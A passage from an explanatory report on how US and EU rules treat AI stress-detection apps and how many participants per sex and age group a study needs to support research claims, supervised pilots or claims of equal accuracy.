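The maker's claims therefore matter as much as the technology. An app that helps people "notice and manage everyday stress" can be a wellness product. If the company advertises the same model as a way to screen for an anxiety disorder, that is a medical claim, and the app is likely to be a medical device. Calling a wellness score "clinical-grade" also raises the question of whether the app is a device.

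A company can sell a wellness product without showing the FDA any test results, including results by sex or age. This leaves a gap in oversight for uses close to clinical care. The nurse who cancels her appointment after a low score can come to harm whether or not the product's website mentions a disease. The European Commission would class the mood-monitoring watch as high-risk, but a company could probably sell it in the US as a wellness product.

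The FDA has published guidance on evaluating medical device results by sex (2014) and by age, race and ethnicity (2017). The FDA recommends that companies recruit women and men in proportions that reflect who has the condition, look for differences between groups, and report what they find. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also recommends reporting performance for relevant groups. These recommendations are not legally binding, but a company that ignored them would have to justify its choice when it applied for approval.

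### How much evidence each use needs

Neither the EU nor the US specifies how many participants each group must include. The thresholds below are judgements based on what tests of different sizes can detect.

#### A research claim

A small study can support a claim about the people it tested if it uses a subject-independent split and includes the minimum report. A fair summary for StressID would be that a model reached a certain accuracy on 53 mostly young adults recorded during one speaking task, and that the test was too small to compare women with men. Such a test would not justify the claim that the model works equally well for both sexes, however small the measured gap.

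#### A supervised pilot

Before people use a system under supervision, its developers should test the finished model on new participants from every group that will take part. A sensible minimum is about 50 stressed and 50 unstressed people in each group. If the model detects 38 of 50 stressed women, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 63% to 86%, which rules out a model that misses half of them. With groups of this size, the test still has a good chance of detecting a gap between women and men only if the gap is at least about 24 percentage points.

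Supervision has to make up for that uncertainty. In the nurse's case, no one should ever cancel an appointment because of a low score, and a trained person should ask how she is sleeping whatever her score. The team should also decide in advance what results would stop the pilot, such as a false positive rate above 40% in any group, and record errors by sex and age band as they occur.

In the EU, such a pilot may count as testing in real-world conditions. The developer would then need a written plan that describes the population, and could use it to list the groups that earlier tests left out. The workplace ban would still apply to a pilot on a company's own staff.

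#### A claim to work for all adults

A claim of equal accuracy across groups needs an equivalence test. If a gap of up to 10 percentage points is tolerable, the test needs about 320 stressed people in each group. Four age bands for each sex make eight groups, or roughly 2,560 people if everyone supplies one stressed and one calm recording. This is a minimum, because each added comparison is another chance for the test to fail.

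The recordings should be made where people will use the product and on the devices they will use. At least some participants should have a second stress label, such as one based on cortisol, to check the first. A test this large would be expensive but feasible, since Topalian and colleagues analysed home voice recordings from 4,155 people.

A company that cannot afford this can make a narrower, accurate claim, such as "Tested on adults aged 18 to 35". The nurse would then know before she started that nobody her age was in the test.
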